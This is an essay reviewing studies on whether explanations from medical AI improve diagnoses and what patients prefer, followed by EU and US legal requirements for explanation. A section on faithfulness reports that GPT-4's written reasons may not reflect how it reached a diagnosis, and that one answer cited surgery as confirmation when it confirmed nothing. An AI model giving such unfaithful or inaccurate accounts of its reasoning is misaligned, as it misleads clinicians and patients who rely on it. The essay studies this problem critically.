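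The written reasons rarely described features absent from the photo. More often, they used vague criteria or features that were only partly visible. In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. This can sound convincing to someone who does not know how irregular a harmless mole can be. When the AI was right, poor written reasons also swayed participants more than poor heat maps or similar images did.

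Doctors reacted differently in the second experiment, in which 153 primary care physicians suggested up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photos of skin diseases. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they did best with the AI's prediction alone, and that written reasons improved their accuracy the least. Wrong advice did not mislead them the way it misled the public. Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasons against their training.

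The doctors' apparent resistance to wrong advice may partly reflect the difficulty of their task. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The public started at about 70% on a simpler task, so their accuracy could fall further. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. The participants in Schaffernak and colleagues' experiments therefore had good reason to prefer doctors who decide before seeing the AI's suggestion.

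Another experiment found a benefit for specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others received one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

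| GPT-4's answer | Share of cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 percentage points |
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors. But radiologists gained more from the versions in which GPT-4 itself was more accurate. The step-by-step version got one more of the 20 cases right than the version with little explanation, so radiologists who copied every answer would have scored 5 percentage points higher with it. The observed advantage was 7.2 points, and it was no longer statistically significant at the usual level after the researchers adjusted for differences in the radiologists' experience and skills.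 The experiment supports giving radiologists the step-by-step version, but it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the explanation itself.

GPT-4 and GPT-4V are old models, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. A more accurate model would mislead people less often, but people could still find its mistakes convincing. Language models can also make a document read better without making it correct. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of clinicians working with these models and found that documentation quality improved, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%.

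### Whether written reasons reflect how the answer arose

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system actually reached its result, which a convincing or medically sound explanation may not do.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a neural network diagnosed a photo, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for the diagnosis. GPT-4V had played no part in making it, so its reasons could not be a record of how the network reached it. They still influenced the public more than heat maps, which came from the network's own calculations.

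When the same model gives both the diagnosis and the reasons, it is harder to tell whether they are connected. Spitzer and colleagues print one of GPT-4's step-by-step answers, about a woman with a tumour in her eye. It begins with the correct diagnosis and then lists the findings that supposedly support it. A language model writes in order, so reasons written after the diagnosis cannot have influenced it. They may match the computation that led to the diagnosis, but the text is not evidence that they do.

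One of the reasons in this answer is also wrong. Under the label "Pathological Confirmation", GPT-4's output includes the fact that surgeons removed the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue. The case description contains no result from that tissue, so the operation did not confirm anything. A radiologist who checked only the final diagnosis would have no reason to notice the error.

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the evidence an explanation refers to. In the 2024 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues scrambled the parts of an image that the heat map marked as important and measured how much the AI's output changed. For written reasons, researchers could similarly remove a symptom the model cites and check whether the diagnosis changes. If it never does, the symptom probably did not matter much.

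Xu and colleagues had three dermatologists rate whether the explanations fitted the photos and would support a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues measured the radiologists' accuracy and how often they followed the AI. Both approaches can show whether an explanation is useful, but not whether it is faithful to how the AI reached its answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cautions that an explanation must also be accurate, and that written reasons and heat maps can make a system seem more interpretable than it is.

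### Wanting an explanation and benefiting from one

Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations improve their decisions. Most physicians in Diprose and colleagues' survey preferred explainable AI, yet the primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment did best without explanations. The radiologists in Baskerville and colleagues' study also welcomed explanations, though these rarely changed their assessments. Because the studies involved different people and tasks, they do not prove that clinicians prefer explanations that make their decisions worse, but they show that researchers have to measure preferences and benefits separately.

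Patients may want an explanation more for the chance to object to a result than for a better diagnosis. The experiments described here did not test whether explanations help patients to object. A patient could use a list of the factors behind a diagnosis to correct a mistake in their records, even if the list did not help them judge the diagnosis. But patients have to suspect that a diagnosis is wrong before they can object to it, and written reasons made people without medical training less likely to suspect a wrong diagnosis.

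How a system presents its reasons may affect people's trust and decisions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a 2026 article about three experiments with an invented disease, reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from AI. Columbia DBMI suggests that AI should help patients bring observations, uncertainties and questions to their doctor instead of a firm conclusion.

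The gap also affects how to read the preference surveys. People who choose an explainable system because they value knowing the reasons can get what they want even if their diagnosis is no more accurate, but those who choose it because they expect fewer mistakes may be disappointed. The conjoint surveys recorded both choices as a preference for explanation and did not establish which benefit people had in mind.

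## Why the studies reach different answers

The studies offered people different choices, so some of the conflicting results can be true at once. The range of performance clearly affected the results, because performance matters more to people when some of the systems are worse than a doctor. This does not explain all of the disagreement. The studies also differed in how they described accuracy, what they meant by an explanation, how long people had to think and what kind of decision the AI made. Researchers have rarely varied these features one at a time.

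### The main findings side by side

The table compares nine studies of patients and the public. One is the German skin cancer survey from Haggenmüller's thesis, also published as a journal letter, *Patients' and dermatologists' preferences in artificial intelligence–driven skin cancer diagnostics* (Haggenmüller, Maron and colleagues, 2024).

| Study | Method and people | Fieldwork | Performance offered | Meaning of "explained" | Final responsibility | What counted more |
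|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ploug and colleagues | Conjoint survey, 1,027 adults in Denmark | After September 2019 | Equal to a physician or better, in words | As explainable as a physician's decision | Varied: physician or system | Explanation (responsibility first overall) |
| Toh and colleagues | Conjoint survey, 596 adults in Singapore | August to October 2023 | Equal to a doctor or better, in words | Can be explained like a doctor's suggestion | Varied: doctor or system | Explanation (responsibility first overall) |
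| Haggenmüller and colleagues | Adaptive conjoint survey, 178 skin cancer patients in Germany | May 2022 to January 2023 | Worse than, equal to or better than a dermatologist, in words | System shows its criteria and the relevant image regions | Not an attribute | Explanation |
| Kühne and colleagues | Vignettes, 3,030 adults in Germany | December 2023 to February 2024 | Wrong more often, as often or less often than doctors | Doctors can trace the system, which is also monitored | Varied: doctors or AI decide | Performance |
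| Bracic and colleagues | Conjoint survey, 3,000 adults in the US | December 2024 to January 2025 | From worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist | Not included | Clinician present or absent | Performance |
| van der Veer and colleagues | Two citizens' juries, 36 people in England | February to March 2019 | 75%, 85% or 95% accurate (below, at or above expert level) | People can trace the reasoning from start to end | Not specified | Performance, in medicine |
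| Nussberger and colleagues | Slider, 112 and 1,344 adults in the US | Before October 2022 | "Not at all" to "completely" accurate | An account of the decision in non-technical terms | AI decides | Performance, modestly |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | Choice of one system, 468 people, mostly in the UK | Published in 2025 | 75%, 85% or 95% accurate | Full, partial or no transparency | Varied: half had to justify their choice | Performance, in medicine |
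| Busch and colleagues | One direct question, 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries | February to November 2023 | "High" or "higher" accuracy | The decision path is clearly comprehensible | Covered by a separate question | Explanation |

Neither date nor country accounts for the studies' different results. Participants favored performance over explanation in both the earliest fieldwork, in early 2019, and the most recent, in the winter of 2024–25. In Germany, skin cancer patients gave explanation more weight, while the general public reacted more strongly to reliability.

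Differences in what "explained" meant may have mattered more. People in Denmark and Singapore compared AI with a doctor, so they may have pictured a medical reason for a diagnosis. The English jurors considered whether anyone could trace how the software reached its answer. A patient could care a lot about the medical reason and little about how the software works. This would fit both results, but none of these studies offered the same people both kinds of explanation.

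### The range of performance levels

An attribute seems more important when its levels are further apart. In Denmark and Singapore, even the least accurate system was as good as a doctor, so respondents never had to consider a worse one. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that including systems worse than a physician would probably have changed the weight of performance. They left these systems out because they expected health professionals to resist them, and because the systems could face legal challenges in some countries.

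If a study included systems worse than a doctor, its results can be recalculated without them. In the German vignettes, reliability changed support for AI in diagnosis by up to 1.48 points and transparency by up to 0.86. Without the level at which AI is wrong more often than doctors, reliability changes support by at most 0.70 points. Its relative importance falls from 46% to 29%, while that of transparency rises from 27% to 35%, making transparency the more important of the two.

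The order would also reverse in the American survey if every AI were at least as good as a general practitioner. A clinician's presence would then count for more than performance.

These calculations assume that people would value the remaining levels the same. In a real survey they might not, because "as good as a doctor" may sound more impressive next to a worse system. Measuring this effect would require randomly assigning people to a wide or a narrow range of performance, which none of the nine teams did.

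The skin cancer survey is an exception. It included AI that was worse than the average dermatologist, yet patients still gave explainability more weight than accuracy. Some of that weight may reflect doubts about whether the system worked. Even so, including AI that performs below doctor level does not guarantee that respondents will put performance first.

### What the Danish utilities predict

The Danish utilities can indicate how much the missing level might have mattered. An average respondent has about an 80% chance of choosing a system that matches a physician in both explainability and performance (utility 0.787) over one that performs significantly better but offers no explanation (−0.569).

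Now suppose the explained system performs worse than a physician, and that this lowers its utility by an amount d, which the survey did not measure. The unexplained system becomes the more likely choice only if

0.787 − d < −0.569, which means d > 1.356

Performance would overtake explanation in relative importance at the same threshold. The range for performance would be 0.586 + d, which would exceed the 1.942 for explanation once d passed 1.356.

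This threshold is demanding because falling below physician level would have to matter 2.3 times as much to respondents as moving from physician level to "significantly better". In the German vignettes, being wrong more often than doctors reduced support only 1.1 times as much as being wrong less often increased it. In the American survey, the corresponding ratio was 1.4.

If Danes had reacted in the same proportions, d would be about 0.65 or 0.84. An average respondent would still be more likely to choose the explained system, with a probability of about 67% or 63%. The comparison is rough because the three surveys used different scales and their respondents may have imagined different degrees of "worse". But it suggests that adding a worse level would have made performance matter more in Denmark, though not necessarily more than explanation.

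The calculation simplifies the survey by using average utilities, leaving out the option "None of these" and assuming that the two systems are alike in every other respect. It also assumes that adding a new level would not change the other utilities.

The juries provide another test, because two of their three systems fell within the Danish range. System B equalled human experts and offered a partial explanation, while system C outperformed them and offered none. The closest Danish levels give these utilities:

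B = −0.270 − 0.319 = −0.589

C = −0.836 + 0.267 = −0.569

The Danish survey results therefore imply a near tie, with a 50.5% chance of choosing C over B. If C counts as only "somewhat better" than a physician, the chance of choosing it falls to 45%. In the juries, 31 people chose C and five chose B for diagnosing strokes, while 33 chose C and two chose B for matching kidneys.

Neither System B nor System C was worse than a doctor, so the range of performance levels cannot directly explain this gap. System A was worse than a doctor and could have contributed indirectly by drawing attention to errors. The Danish and English levels also do not match exactly. Still, the gap is so large that something else about the juries probably favoured accuracy.

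### Words, percentages and the form of the question

One possible reason is that not all the studies gave percentages. Jurors could see that system B would get 15 decisions in every 100 wrong and system C only five. Danish respondents read that a system was "significantly better" than a physician, and Ploug and colleagues note that the respondents' choices depended partly on how well they thought physicians perform. Someone who believes that doctors are nearly always right would see little room for improvement.

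Describing performance in words does not always lead people to prefer explanation, though. The German and American surveys of the general public also used words, and performance had the largest effect in both. None of the nine teams randomly assigned some people to verbal descriptions and others to percentages. Hunsicker and colleagues came closest by comparing accuracy rates with error rates, but both versions used numbers, and people's choices did not differ significantly between them.

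Hekler and Buettner cite a study by Benda and colleagues in which 57.8% of participants felt uncomfortable with an unexplainable AI system that was more than 98% accurate, and 76.6% felt uncomfortable when the system was 90% accurate. Hekler and Buettner take this as evidence that patients want explainable AI even at the expense of accuracy. However, people can feel uncomfortable with an unexplained system and still prefer it to one that makes more mistakes. The difference of almost 19 percentage points also suggests that accuracy strongly affects how willing people are to do without an explanation.

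Results also depend on whether people rate one feature or choose between two. Nussberger and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they used the same five scenarios for both tasks. Participants rated explanation as more than moderately important at every level of accuracy, but leaned towards accuracy when a slider made them trade one for the other. The two tasks had separate samples, so this was not a randomised comparison of question formats, but the similar definitions and scenarios make the format a likely cause of the difference.

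People who have to choose between accuracy and explanation do not always choose accuracy. In the 43-country survey, most hospital patients picked the explainable system, which the question also described as highly accurate. The amount of accuracy people had to give up probably affected their answers more than having to choose did.

The number of attributes may also have affected the results. Jurors weighed accuracy against explanation, whereas Danish and Singaporean respondents compared three systems on six attributes. Toh and colleagues warn that people may simplify such complex tasks. For example, someone might look for a responsible doctor, then for a good explanation, and never consider performance.

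Ploug and colleagues mention a survey in which industry experts chose AI for maintaining aeroplane turbines based on only three features. Performance received 61% of the weight, explainability 20% and the effort of introducing the system 19%. This fits the idea that performance gets more weight when there are fewer features to consider. But the experts may also have different priorities from patients, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

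### Deliberation and familiarity with AI

The jurors spent five days on the subject, which may have made them more willing to accept unexplained AI. In Hunsicker and colleagues' medical setting, people decided within minutes and preferred accuracy much less strongly than the jurors did, which fits this explanation. However, that experiment also involved a different disease and gave people a different role.

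No study in the table isolated the effect of deliberation. Before the juries met, organisers asked applicants how comfortable they were with automating more decisions, but not which of the three systems they would choose, so the votes cannot show how many jurors changed their minds. If any did, the evidence they heard may have mattered as much as the time they had to discuss it.

The evidence on familiarity with AI is weaker and inconsistent. In the skin cancer survey, patients who had taken part in AI research gave more weight to explainability and less to accuracy than other patients did, but this group was small and may have differed in other ways.

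In Denmark, people who were hopeful about AI gave performance slightly more weight, and so did people who feared it. Neither attitude was related to how much weight they gave explanation, and neither is the same as experience with AI.

In the 43-country survey, about 13% of patients had never heard of AI, and another 59% said they knew only a little about it, for example from a television documentary. Patients' preference for explainable AI hardly varied with how much they knew. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to let a randomly chosen group use a medical AI system for some time and then compare their choices with those of people who had not used one. None of these studies did so.

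### Responsibility and the kind of decision

Patients may need less explanation if a doctor is responsible for their care. Ploug and colleagues argue that patients may be able to rely on their trust in professionals if the professionals understand the system. If neither patients nor professionals understand it, they can only trust the system itself. Hekler and Buettner report that Riedl and colleagues found that trust, satisfaction and willingness to follow treatment were highest with doctors alone, lower with doctors using AI and lowest with AI alone.

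The Danish and Singaporean surveys varied responsibility at random, so they isolated its effect on which system people chose, but they do not show whether it changes the importance of an explanation. In the calculation for Denmark, a responsible physician adds 1.900 to the utility of both systems, so the difference between them stays at 1.356 and the predicted choice stays at 80%. This follows from adding up the utilities and is not a finding about patients. To test whether responsibility matters in this way, researchers would need to estimate an interaction, that is, whether explanation is worth less when a physician is responsible.

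Nussberger and colleagues ran the closest test, randomly describing AI as either recommending or making decisions. The odds of rating explanation as more important were 1.23 times as high when AI made the decisions, but the confidence interval ran from 0.90 to 1.67, so the difference could be due to chance. Participants also rated many uses outside medicine, and someone who receives a recommendation is not always responsible for the result.

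The juries show that people may choose accuracy even when responsibility is unclear. Jurors asked who would be accountable for a wrong decision only in the two medical scenarios, where nearly all of them chose the unexplained system.

There is better evidence that preferences depend on the kind of decision. The same jurors voted on the same three accuracy levels in four scenarios, and support for the unexplained system ranged from 92% for kidney matching to 22% for criminal justice. Hunsicker and colleagues randomly assigned people to a setting and also found the strongest preference for accuracy in medicine. Differences between settings can explain why surveys about AI in general give different results from those about medicine, but not why medical studies disagree.

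The juries provide little evidence that competition between patients for scarce organs makes people want more explanation from AI than they want for a routine diagnosis. More jurors considered an explanation important for kidney matching than for stroke diagnosis (13 compared with ten), but two more also chose the unexplained system for kidney matching. The scenarios differed in other ways, so scarcity may not be the reason for either difference.

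Nussberger and colleagues isolated the effect of scarcity by changing only the supply in otherwise identical scenarios. Scarcity made people rate explanation as more important and moved their slider answers slightly towards accuracy, though this shift was not significant in every experiment. The scenarios included allocating vaccines but not diagnosing disease, so the comparison between diagnosis and organ allocation remains untested.

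The seriousness of the illness may also affect the answers. In a survey by Busch and colleagues, 11.4% of patients would not accept AI for any disease, 27.9% would accept it only for minor illnesses, and 34.0% would accept it even for severe ones such as cancer. A survey about a rash may therefore produce different answers from one about melanoma, even if respondents choose between the same levels of accuracy and explanation.

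### How well stated choices predict real ones

All nine studies asked about hypothetical systems, and people may act differently when their own health is at stake. This concern applies to choice experiments in general. Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* that health services increasingly use these experiments to design products, so it is essential to know whether their predictions hold in real life.

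*How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) combined six studies that compared the experiments' predictions with people's real decisions. The experiments usually identified people who went on to accept a health service or product (sensitivity 88%, confidence interval 81% to 92%), but they often failed to identify those who declined it (specificity 34%, confidence interval 23% to 46%).

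Suppose 100 people accept a service and 100 decline it. At these rates, a choice experiment would correctly predict 88 of the acceptances and only 34 of the refusals. It would wrongly predict that the other 66 people who declined would accept, giving a total of 154 predicted acceptances instead of 100. If the same applies to medical AI, surveys may considerably overestimate how many people would agree to use it.

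These figures are less informative about explanation and accuracy. An experiment could overestimate how many people would accept any AI system and still correctly show which system they would prefer. It could also accurately predict how many would accept a system but be wrong about why. The pooled results concern whether people take up an option, so they neither confirm nor refute the weights in the Danish or German surveys.

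Evidence of real choices between medical AI systems is hard to collect because patients seldom get to choose. Busch and colleagues note that patients may not even get the chance to consent to the use of AI. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment on actual behaviour in which people avoided relying on an AI system that recommended jokes if it seemed opaque, even though they knew it outperformed humans. But a bad joke does little harm, so people may behave differently when a mistake could harm their health.

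There is also an argument for asking about hypothetical choices. Ploug and colleagues want general policy to reflect what people prefer when they are not in the distress of a real medical decision. Their approach is reasonable for learning what the public considers a good rule, but it does not help a hospital predict how many of its patients will accept a system.

### A study that could settle the question

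A decisive study would ask the same people to choose between AI systems that are less accurate and more accurate than doctors, with accuracy stated in numbers. For example, if doctors find 80 out of 100 cancers, respondents could compare AI systems that find 70, 80 or 90. False alarms would need separate figures, because patients disagree about whether a missed cancer or a false alarm is worse.

The study would also vary the explanation offered: none, a list of the factors that mattered, a medical reason like one a doctor might give, or a model whose logic people can follow from start to end. Researchers would vary monitoring and trial evidence separately, so that a preference for a well-tested system was not mistaken for a preference for an explanation. They would also vary the doctor's responsibility separately and estimate whether it changes the value of each kind of explanation.

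The results would be most useful as a number of errors. If E is the utility of a particular explanation and M is the utility lost with each additional missed cancer per 100, people would accept

E / M additional missed cancers per 100 in return for the explanation

Hendrix's survey of American primary care providers allows this calculation for doctors, but none of the systems in it missed more cancers than the average radiologist. The new study would show whether people still accept more errors once a system is worse than a doctor.

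Random assignment could then separate most of the other causes. One group would see only systems at least as good as a doctor, as in Denmark, while another would see the full range of performance. A third would see the full range described in words instead of numbers, and a fourth would see the numbers but hear evidence and deliberate before answering. Everyone would rate the importance of explanation on its own, and each group would consider both a routine diagnosis and the allocation of organs.

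Such a study would have to be large. Kühne and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference of 0.5 points between two groups on their seven-point scale requires 204 people per group, and that detecting a difference of 0.2 points requires 1,272. Four groups of the larger size would total about 5,100 people, and running a group that deliberates costs far more than an online survey. Researchers might have to accept a smaller deliberating group, which could reveal only large effects.

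The last step would be to compare the answers with real decisions. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* offers a possible model. It used six choice experiments on flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening, with 1,200 respondents for each, to examine what a survey needs to predict real choices. A screening programme could do something similar for AI by surveying people and later letting them choose how their own scans are read.

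## What laws and regulators require

Patients in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have no general legal right to an explanation of each result from an AI medical device. Most legal duties cover what manufacturers must tell hospitals and clinicians. The EU has postponed its main duties for AI medical devices until August 2028. Patients have stronger rights when software makes a decision about them without real human involvement, or when AI helps decide who gets access to a service.

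### Information for hospitals under the EU AI Act

Most of the requirements in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. Medical AI can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or because of what an organisation uses it for.

The product route is based on Annex I of the Act, which lists EU product safety laws. Under this route, a medical device that is an AI system, or uses one as a safety component, is high-risk if a notified body must assess it, according to *Data and Digital*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. Notified bodies are independent organisations that check products before they go on sale. The other route is based on Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as deciding who is eligible for public services. Most AI that reads scans or suggests diagnoses would be high-risk only through the product route.

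The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what providers (the companies that supply a system) must tell deployers (the organisations that use it). Deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and maintenance needs.

The wording is firmer on performance than on explanation. Instructions must always state the accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, how the provider measured it, and what could lower it. But providers have to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate".

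A hospital that buys a black-box model for reading mammograms would therefore learn the model's sensitivity and specificity, but might get no reasons for individual results. Article 13 does not ban such models. It is still unclear how much explanation a radiologist needs to "interpret" a deep neural network's output, and the technical standards that could answer this are late.

The European Commission's *Article 14* concerns the people who oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Providers must enable them to:

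- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on automated output
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the interpretation tools available
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system

A heat map could count as an interpretation tool, but in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps did not help clinicians recover from the errors of biased models. A hospital could therefore have such a tool and still miss the problems that oversight is supposed to catch.

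Articles 13 and 14 give patients no information directly. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains, but only for the uses in Annex III. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one directly. This rule covers a patient who types symptoms into a chatbot, but it does not require a hospital to tell patients that an algorithm processed their scans, because they do not interact with the algorithm.

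### Who can ask for an explanation under Article 86

The Act does contain a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" if all of the following conditions hold:

- the deployer took a decision about them on the basis of the output of a high-risk system
- Annex III lists the system's use (systems for critical infrastructure are excluded)
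- the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree
- they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights
- no other EU law already gives them this right

The second condition excludes most AI medical devices. Patients have no right to an explanation under Article 86 if a device is high-risk only because of Annex I, however serious the diagnosis. The device must also serve a purpose listed in Annex III.

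Several entries in Annex III concern health care. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists AI that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to judge whether people are eligible for health services. It also lists AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, and AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending help. The same entry on emergencies covers the triage of patients, so some triage software could be both a medical device and an Annex III system.

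A small difference in what an AI system is used for can determine whether it is high-risk. In examples published by the European Commission, AI that judges whether someone is eligible for preventive screening is high-risk, but AI that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude people or otherwise influence their access.

Two scenarios from the UK citizens' juries show how this might work in the EU. If software diagnoses a stroke from a brain scan, the patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86. If a public body uses software to decide who is eligible for a donated kidney, a patient who is turned down might have that right. The patient who receives the kidney would not, because the decision did not harm them.

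Even a patient who meets all the conditions could not demand an account of how the software calculated its result. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A hospital might explain that software ranked the patients, that a committee made the final choice, and that the patient's tissue type and time on the waiting list counted most. This explanation covers both how AI was used and reasons that a doctor could give.

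### The dates set by the Digital Omnibus

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The recitals, which give the reasons for the law, mention the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Articles 13, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other products under Annex I. For medical devices, this is a year later than the original date.

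A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the rules start to apply can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Hospitals could therefore still be buying devices without Article 13 instructions after August 2028.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus postponed only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is not in any of them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing, explains that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, so the right to an explanation formally already exists.

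But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list Article 86 among the rules that authorities have enforced since August 2026. Until a court or the Commission clarifies when the right applies, patients cannot count on getting an explanation under Article 86.

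### Proposals to take medical devices out of the high-risk rules

The AI Act's requirements for medical devices could be reduced before they take effect. Manufacturers already have to comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), or with the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) for tests on samples such as blood, and they object to overlapping requirements under the AI Act.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving both regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B. They would apply to medical devices only if the Commission later adopted an act making specific requirements binding, so Articles 13 and 14 would no longer bind manufacturers by default. The change would matter less for Article 86, which never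 covered most devices.

The European Parliament backed the move by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. The national governments in the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules, and their position prevailed in the final Omnibus, according to the industry association MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. Machinery moved to Section B, but medical devices stayed in Section A.

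As a compromise, the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where the AI Act's requirements for products in Section A can be limited because another EU law offers equal or better protection. Articles 13 and 14 can be limited in this way. For example, if device law already required the same information about accuracy, a manufacturer might not have to provide it twice. The limits must not reduce the overall level of protection.

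The larger question has come up again in the revision of the MDR and IVDR, which Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) predicted would be the main forum for it. Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council must also agree before anything changes, so manufacturers preparing for August 2028 do not yet know which requirements they will face.

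### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people in the EU a separate right to an explanation. This right depends on how a decision was made, not on whether the AI is high-risk.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Even then, the decision can normally use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. When a decision is based on consent or a contract, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

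Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. If a doctor considers an AI result along with other evidence and then decides, the decision is not solely automated, so this right does not normally apply.

A doctor's signature may not be enough to avoid the rules on automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this is the case when a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The same reasoning might apply to a hospital that follows a risk score almost automatically, but this is uncertain because the ruling concerned credit.

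Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap because it also covers decisions in which a person takes part. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, considers this right complementary to the one in the GDPR, and relevant only where the GDPR does not already provide an explanation. A patient whose doctor uses AI to help make a diagnosis will often have neither right.

The CJEU explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

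An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores for comparison. The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand them. A company also cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation.

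The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. For a tool that predicts falls, a hospital might tell a patient that their score would have been below the threshold without the sedative. This explanation is more informative than a list of the most important factors, but it does not require an interpretable model, because developers can test a black box by changing one input and observing the output.

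The words "actually applied" could matter for language models, because the reasons they write may not be faithful to how they reached a result. On a natural reading of the judgment, an unfaithful explanation would not be enough, even if it was easy to understand. The Court did not consider this kind of explanation.

A company also cannot withhold an explanation simply by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

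Even when a doctor makes the decision, another part of Article 15 lets patients obtain the personal data that an organisation holds about them and check whether the data are correct. The CJEU found that this right covers a customer's credit profile, so it would probably cover a hospital's risk score for a patient too. A patient could then discover that the hospital had recorded a fall that never happened, even without knowing how the software weighed it.

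### Explanation as an exemption in the United States

Federal law in the United States uses explanation to decide which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns such as an ECG.
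- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as guidelines.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition gives companies an incentive to explain their software's recommendations but doesn't require them to. Software that explains its recommendations well enough may avoid FDA regulation altogether. A company can still sell a black-box model, but it has to meet the requirements for medical devices, which include showing that the product is safe and effective. AI that reads mammograms or photos of moles is a device whether or not it explains its recommendations, because it analyses images.

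In its guidance, the FDA recommends that companies describe the software's logic or methods in plain language, along with the data behind it and the results of validation studies. Clinicians should also be able to see which patient information the software used and what was missing. A company can meet much of this by giving medical reasons and test evidence, without making every calculation traceable. The FDA is wary of software for emergencies because a clinician with seconds to act has no time to review this information.

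The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that recommended a single option instead of several generally counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Clinicians must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

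In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued non-binding transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices. The principles define transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic. The phrase "when available" allows for devices whose logic no one can explain. The principles recommend informing patients as well as professionals, and also cover known biases and gaps in the evidence.

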